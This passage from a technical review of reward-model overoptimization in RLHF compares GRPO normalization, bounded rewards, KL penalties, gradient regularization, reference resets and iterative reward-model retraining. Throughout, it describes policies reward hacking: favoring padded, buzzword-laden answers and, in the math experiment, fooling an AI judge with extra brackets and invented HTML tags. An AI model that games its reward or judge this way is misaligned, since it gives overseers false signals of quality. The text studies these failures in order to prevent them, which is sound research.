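The dialogue gains are larger, but it's hard to credit them to the bound. ArmoRM's scores are tiny, averaging 0.05 before training and 0.08 after. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, the sigmoid was almost linear over the whole range, so normalization would have canceled its effect here too.

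Some reward models have a bound built in. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained PrefBERT, a small reward model whose last step is a sigmoid, and used it with GRPO. GPT-4 rated the resulting policies almost the same as policies trained on a much larger, unbounded reward model (3.98 against 3.99 out of 5 for the 3-billion-parameter versions). Human evaluators found that the policies trained on the unbounded model tended to be long-winded. But PrefBERT also compares each response with a reference answer and was trained on different data, and either difference could explain the more concise writing.

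### Ways to keep the bound's effect

The simplest way to preserve the sigmoid's flattening is to drop GRPO's division by the group standard deviation. In the table of example groups, applying the sigmoid and then mean-centering gives the bunched group about 1/2,200 of the spread-out group's weight, compared with 1/100 for mean-centered raw scores. If the scores on every prompt are high, Adam will gradually scale the steps back up unless a KL penalty holds the policy in place. With a KL coefficient of zero, mean-centering a bounded reward might only change which prompts dominate the update.

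In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with mean-centered advantages. The reward averages a score on prompt-specific criteria, an overall quality rating and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as length. They trained four models for about 800 steps with GSPO, the GRPO variant that clips whole responses. Average scores over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. This shows that the combination can work in practice, but comparing models before and after training doesn't show whether the bound delayed a decline.

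Baldo and colleagues showed in their runs that mean-centering without a bound is not enough. An informative experiment would combine PAR with mean-centered advantages and track both proxy and gold rewards.

Removing the division can also stop a policy from learning something useful. *GDPO* (2026) reports training models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, the figure averaged 0% over five runs, and the calls were slightly less accurate. The same magnification of minor reward components that spreads warm opening lines may also teach correct formatting.

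A compromise is to set a minimum for the divisor. Suppose that, after applying the sigmoid, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation or by 0.05, whichever is larger. The spread-out example group keeps its advantages because its standard deviation is 0.10. In the bunched group, the top advantage falls from 1.60 to 0.0014. Because the sigmoid converts scores to preference probabilities, a minimum of 0.05 means five percentage points for any reward model.

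The constant that code adds to the standard deviation, 0.000001 in Wang's software, already acts as a very low floor. It barely affects the example group near 6 points, but it would cut the advantages by more than half if the group were near 10. *SD-E$^2$* (2026) divides by the standard deviation only when it exceeds a threshold. But it applies this rule to the whole batch, and GRPO then divides by each group's standard deviation, which largely undoes any protection for groups with bunched scores.

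A hard ceiling works better than a sigmoid when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because it creates exact ties. If every score above 5 counts as 5, four responses that all score above 5 get advantages of zero. A KL penalty, if there is one, then pulls the policy back toward the reference model. But if three responses reach the ceiling and the fourth falls 0.01 points short, the three get advantages of 0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73, so the training signal stays at full strength until all four reach the ceiling. The ceiling should also apply to the score relative to a reference response, since a raw score of 5 can be ordinary on one prompt and exceptional on another. The reward-shaping study reports its ceiling experiments only for PPO.

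Clipping scores to a moving range gives less protection than a fixed bound. One of the study's baselines clipped scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean, so the upper limit rose as the policy's scores rose. Clipping GRPO's advantages after normalization would limit outliers, but it would do little to reduce the small differences that normalization magnifies when a group's scores are close together.

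A bounded reward can also level off too soon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO training in which a judge compared each answer with a fixed anchor answer. The developers first used the judge's preference logits as the reward, but these saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward for slight or nonexistent improvements. Verdicts on a five-level scale worked better. A coarse scale also often gives answers of similar quality exactly the same score, which leaves no small differences for GRPO to magnify when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

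To avoid such ties, *PAIR* (2026) uses a softened sigmoid that keeps its scores away from 0 and 1, because a group whose scores have all saturated gives the policy no learning signal. Losing that signal is a drawback when the reward is reliable, but it may be what the developer wants when the reward model is wrong at high scores.

### Why errors among the best responses do the most harm

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to worry most about high scores. They express both the gold reward and the proxy reward as percentiles among the reference policy's responses, from 0 to 1. Let $q(u)$ be the true percentile of a response that the proxy places at percentile $u$. If training reaches the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, the average true percentile, which equals the win rate against the reference policy, is

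$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The KL depends only on $\beta$, not on the proxy's mistakes. The exponential weight makes mistakes about the highest-ranked responses very harmful. At $\beta = 0.1$, about 63% of the trained policy's outputs come from the tenth of responses that the proxy ranks highest, and almost none come from the lowest tenth.

Zhang and colleagues computed how the win rate changes with KL when the proxy ranks the best or the worst responses in reverse order. The table shows the results of their formula for several such errors.

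| Error in the proxy's ranking | Win rate at 0.6 nats | At 1.3 nats | At 2.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 90% | 98% |
| Worst half reversed | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| Worst 90% reversed | 48% | 64% | 97% |
| Best 10% reversed | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Best half reversed | 63% | 60% | 52% |

A proxy that correctly ranks only the best tenth of responses performs poorly at low KL but almost perfectly at a KL of 2.9 nats. If a proxy reverses the ranking of the best half, the win rate rises from 50% to about 63% and then falls, as is typical of overoptimization.

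In the same model, suppose a ceiling makes the proxy score every response in the top half equally. With a weak KL penalty, the policy then spreads over that half in the same proportions as the reference policy, with a win rate of 75% and a KL of at most 0.69 nats. If the proxy's order within the top half was reversed, the win rate would eventually have been 50% without the ceiling, so the ceiling helps. If the order was correct, the ceiling gives up most of the possible improvement.

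A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores and doesn't create these ties, so the response with the highest proxy reward remains the best choice. A KL penalty can stop the policy from concentrating on that response, but only if the flattened reward stays small relative to the penalty. GRPO upsets this balance when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The analysis assumes that equally good responses always get equal proxy scores. This excludes length bias, an important kind of error that can do harm at any level of quality.

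Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rewards from rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a response met, so it could not exceed 1. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the final win rates against Qwen3-8B, while GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against the criteria during training.

Rubrics written from the prompt alone often failed to separate good answers from excellent ones, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong answers from other models and had it add criteria that distinguished them. With four diverse pairs per prompt, the win rate rose from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions.

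In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, even though the reward was bounded. The improved rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose only from 66.2% to 69.8%. Improving the rubrics with four strong but less diverse pairs gave slightly higher agreement on strong answers (49.2%) but slightly lower win rates, so accuracy on strong answers doesn't fully explain the improvement.

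## What else delays the decline in quality?

Besides changing the KL penalty or transforming the scores, developers can train the policy for fewer steps, give less weight to uncertain scores, steer the policy toward responses the reward model scores accurately, or keep retraining the reward model on new preference data. Retraining has the best evidence, though it did not eliminate overoptimization.

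### Fewer steps against the reward model

The simplest remedy is to stop early. The final reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps, with preference rewards used only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, based on a decline in performance on complex reasoning tasks. For reasoning problems, it used no learned reward model because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training.

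A decline in reasoning is only indirect evidence that chat answers have become worse, and it can't show when they began to. Training on chat prompts can weaken reasoning even when the reward model scores the chat answers correctly.

DeepSeek also tried to make the reward model harder to exploit. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. Across the 66,000 remaining pairs, the preferred and rejected responses were similar in length overall, which reduces length bias. For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning.

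A step limit prevents the decline if training ends before the gold reward peaks. It requires no extra compute, but any later improvement is lost. Other developers can't simply copy the 400-step limit, because the drift per step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the reward model.

### Discounting uncertain scores

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize GRPO in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* for treating all the scores in a group as equally reliable. In their example, the group consists of four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A concise, useful response scores 8, and a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one 1.66.

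They say GRPO's normalization amplifies the unreliable score. But subtracting the mean makes the useful response's advantage negative, as in the earlier example of a broken response scoring 100. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the long response's advantage, which would otherwise be 11.

The UARM method uses a reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each response and takes the middle of the predicted distribution as the score. It uses held-out ratings to adjust the ranges so that about 90% of them contain the true rating, and it treats a score with a wide range as unreliable.

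UARM converts the width of each range into a noise variance $n_i^2$. It then subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores, which leaves an estimate $s^2$ of the real variation in quality. If the result is negative, $s^2$ becomes a tiny positive constant. With $\mu$ as the group's mean score, the advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

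For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, UARM's advantages are −1.03, −0.52, 0 and 1.55, almost the same as GRPO's. For scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.05 with the same noise, $s^2$ and all the advantages are nearly zero. UARM therefore doesn't magnify tiny score gaps as GRPO does, which may be its most useful property. Pan and colleagues don't mention this. They write that UARM reduces to GRPO when the noise is equal across a group, but that is true only of the relative advantages within the group, not of the group's weight in the batch.

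UARM works less well on its own example. If the long response has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1, the long response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean and divides by a smaller number.

The noise estimate also looks too high. UARM divides the full width of the 90% range by 1.645, but for a normal distribution that range is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The formula therefore doubles the noise estimate, which makes the method more cautious than its derivation implies.

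No one yet knows whether UARM delays overoptimization. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but their experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings, and they leave wider tests in reinforcement learning to future work. On the half of the UltraFeedback test responses with the least uncertainty, UARM's scores explained 79.4% of the variation in ratings, compared with 77.0% for the best alternative. SignCert-PO, which also discounts unreliable score gaps, does have results from training against a gold model.

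UARM's ranges may also become too narrow as the policy drifts, since the held-out ratings cover only ordinary responses. If raters consistently overrate long answers, the reward model will predict high ratings for them with little uncertainty. The method adds little compute during training, but it needs numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Pan and colleagues also set aside 20% of the training data for calibration.

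### Looking for flat maxima

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without tying it to a reference policy. The method looks for flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights barely lower its average proxy reward.

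At a flat maximum, they argue, similar responses tend to get similar scores. If true quality also changes gradually between similar responses, a large score gap between two of them must be a mistake. Let $P$ be the share of response pairs that are similar but have score gaps above $K$, and let $D$ be the largest possible true gap between similar responses, with $D$ below $K$. They prove that the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

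$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(D)\big)^2 P$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If a tenth of the pairs have score gaps above 3 but true gaps of at most 0.5, the excess is at least 0.02. A policy that avoids sharp maxima produces fewer such pairs, so this part of the error shrinks.

The argument linking flat maxima to similar scores treats responses as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. It also covers only abrupt errors. A reward model that scores responses slightly higher for each extra sentence has a smooth error, which a policy can exploit even at a perfectly flat maximum. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favor flat but incorrect maxima.

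Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the code computes the usual gradient, moves the weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients approximates the gradient of the penalty. The gradient of $J$ is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, so the penalty must work by discouraging steep climbs toward the peak.

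All the experiments use Dr. GRPO, which suits the gradient penalty because its gradient shrinks when nearby responses have similar scores. A small gradient therefore indicates a flat reward. If the algorithm also divided by each group's standard deviation, tightly clustered scores could still produce a large gradient, and the penalty would no longer measure flatness in the same way.

### Moving the reference policy

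Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes doing the same every 400 steps. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference every 200 steps. The gradient grew just after each reset and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses also fell. They conclude that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

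The table gives percentage win rates against reference responses. For TL;DR, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model labeled the preference data and judged the results; for AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano did both.

| Policy and task | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, TL;DR | 17.8 | – | 62.2 | 78.1 | – |
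| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 25.6 | – | 68.5 | 76.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, TL;DR | 16.4 | – | 54.1 | 70.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TL;DR | 28.1 | – | 82.5 | 82.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaFarm | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Ono's Dr. GRPO run finished at 21.0%, but Ono tried no KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues tried six from 0.03 to 0.08, and their smallest Pythia policy scored 62.2% on the same task. This suggests that a well-chosen KL penalty can prevent much of the decline, although they also had more than twice as many preference pairs.

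Resets could help simply by loosening the penalty. Under the standard objective, $k$ rounds of training with a reset after each lead to the same policy as a single long run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compared training with resets and a coefficient of 0.3 against training with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.06. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets, which shows that resets did more than change how far training went. Few experiments in this literature compare policies at roughly equal proxy reward.

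Flatness may not be the whole explanation. The experiments used GRPO's usual $k_3$ penalty in the loss, and the gradient of this penalty is accurate only while the policy is close to the reference. Each reset brings the policy and reference back together, which also makes the gradient accurate again. Repeating the comparison with $k_1$ in the reward would separate the effect of flatness from the effect of correcting the gradient.

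Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at all three model sizes on AlpacaFarm. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers repeated the whole process with two more starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model. These runs all stopped early, based on the win rate during training, so they show that the policy reached a higher peak but not whether it stayed there.

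The advantage may not carry over to TL;DR. In a separate test of design choices with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the best run with gradient regularization reached 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. The gradient regularization result comes from a single run.

The best evidence that gradient regularization prevents a decline comes from math problems graded by a fallible AI judge. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the correct solution in its prompt. A policy of the same size started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% without regularization, but it finished at 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained without regularization learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers didn't tune either penalty for this task, so the evidence that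 both penalties help is stronger than the evidence that gradient regularization works better than a KL penalty.

Gradient regularization adds little to training time when generating responses takes most of it. In one math experiment, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds. Gradient regularization also removes the need to run a reference policy. Resets require many more training steps because reward model accuracy improves mostly after the proxy reward has stopped rising.

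### A reward model that follows the policy

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy drifts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which does this without collecting new preferences. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal representation of each response as well as the text. An added attention layer extracts information from this representation and blends it with the reward model's own representation. The extracted information's share of the blend grows to 30% or 40% during training. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer.

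R2M takes its training labels from the reward model itself, treating the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If a padded answer gets the highest score, R2M trains the reward model to score such answers even higher. These labels alone seem unlikely to correct a consistent mistake.

R2M's second loss term is meant to widen the score gaps within a group when responses become similar. But R2M computes the term from normalized scores, so doubling every gap leaves it unchanged. The term instead favors groups in which one response scores far above the rest, and GRPO gives that response a larger advantage.

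R2M still improved results. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for the two chat models. For TL;DR, it shows the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 15.5 | 42.3 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 29.5 | 22.7 | 75.2 |
| GRPO, retraining the scoring layer only | 32.0 | 23.5 | 67.0 |
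| GRPO, policy's representation without retraining | 25.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| GRPO, R2M | 35.6 | 25.8 | 81.0 |

Retraining the scoring layer alone helped slightly in chat and hurt summarization, so most of R2M's gain seems to depend on the policy's representation. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's representations of preferred and rejected responses differ, which could explain how accuracy improved without new labels. The Llama policy's answers were about 9% shorter than under ordinary GRPO, so the gain didn't come from extra length.

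These experiments don't show whether R2M delays a decline. The chat runs had only about 100 rounds of sampling, the baseline policies finished well above their starting points, and the researchers published benchmark scores only for the final models. They recorded higher rewards and more drift with R2M in runs that used RLOO, but R2M keeps changing the reward model, so its rewards aren't comparable with those from a fixed one. The researchers describe the extra computation as negligible, but developers need access to the internals of both models and have to pass large representations between them.

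### New preferences in every round

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the more expensive alternative of collecting new preferences from the latest policy, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. They ran four rounds with PPO on AlpacaFarm instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ended with 6,000 PPO steps under a very weak KL penalty.

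In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL passed about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL. The best results came from training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far.

More data should help, but it isn't the only reason for the improvement. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more data than the first reward model. Comparisons of responses from an optimized policy therefore seem more useful than the same number from the starting model.

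Baldo and colleagues retrained their counseling reward model once and found no such benefit, perhaps because their new pairs covered only faults that Dynalize's penalties already described. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold model compared the policy's responses directly, so any kind of mistake could affect its choice. The same gold model also measured final quality, which makes these results more favorable than they would be with human labelers who sometimes disagree.

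When the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all the models so far worked no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, combining their scores came close to the results from training on all the data. But running several reward models at once takes more memory and time during policy training.

Iteration reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small gap between proxy and gold rewards remained after the fourth. In every round, the two reward distributions also grew further apart at high KL, even when their averages were close, so a policy trained for long enough would probably exploit new errors in the reward model. All four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for these very small models. For a real chat model, collecting new human judgments in every round would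 be the larger expense.

GRPO might make this procedure easier to run. It divides rewards by their group's standard deviation, so developers could keep the same KL coefficient when a new reward model has a different range of scores.

The choice of starting policy mattered as much as the data. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the policy it had been trained from worked better on average, but runs that had already declined badly still did not recover. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative GRPO also continues from the current policy, but mistakes probably accumulated more slowly there because its reward model approximated a correctness check. Developers who use a preference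 reward model and plan to retrain should save a checkpoint from before the decline, because a better reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.
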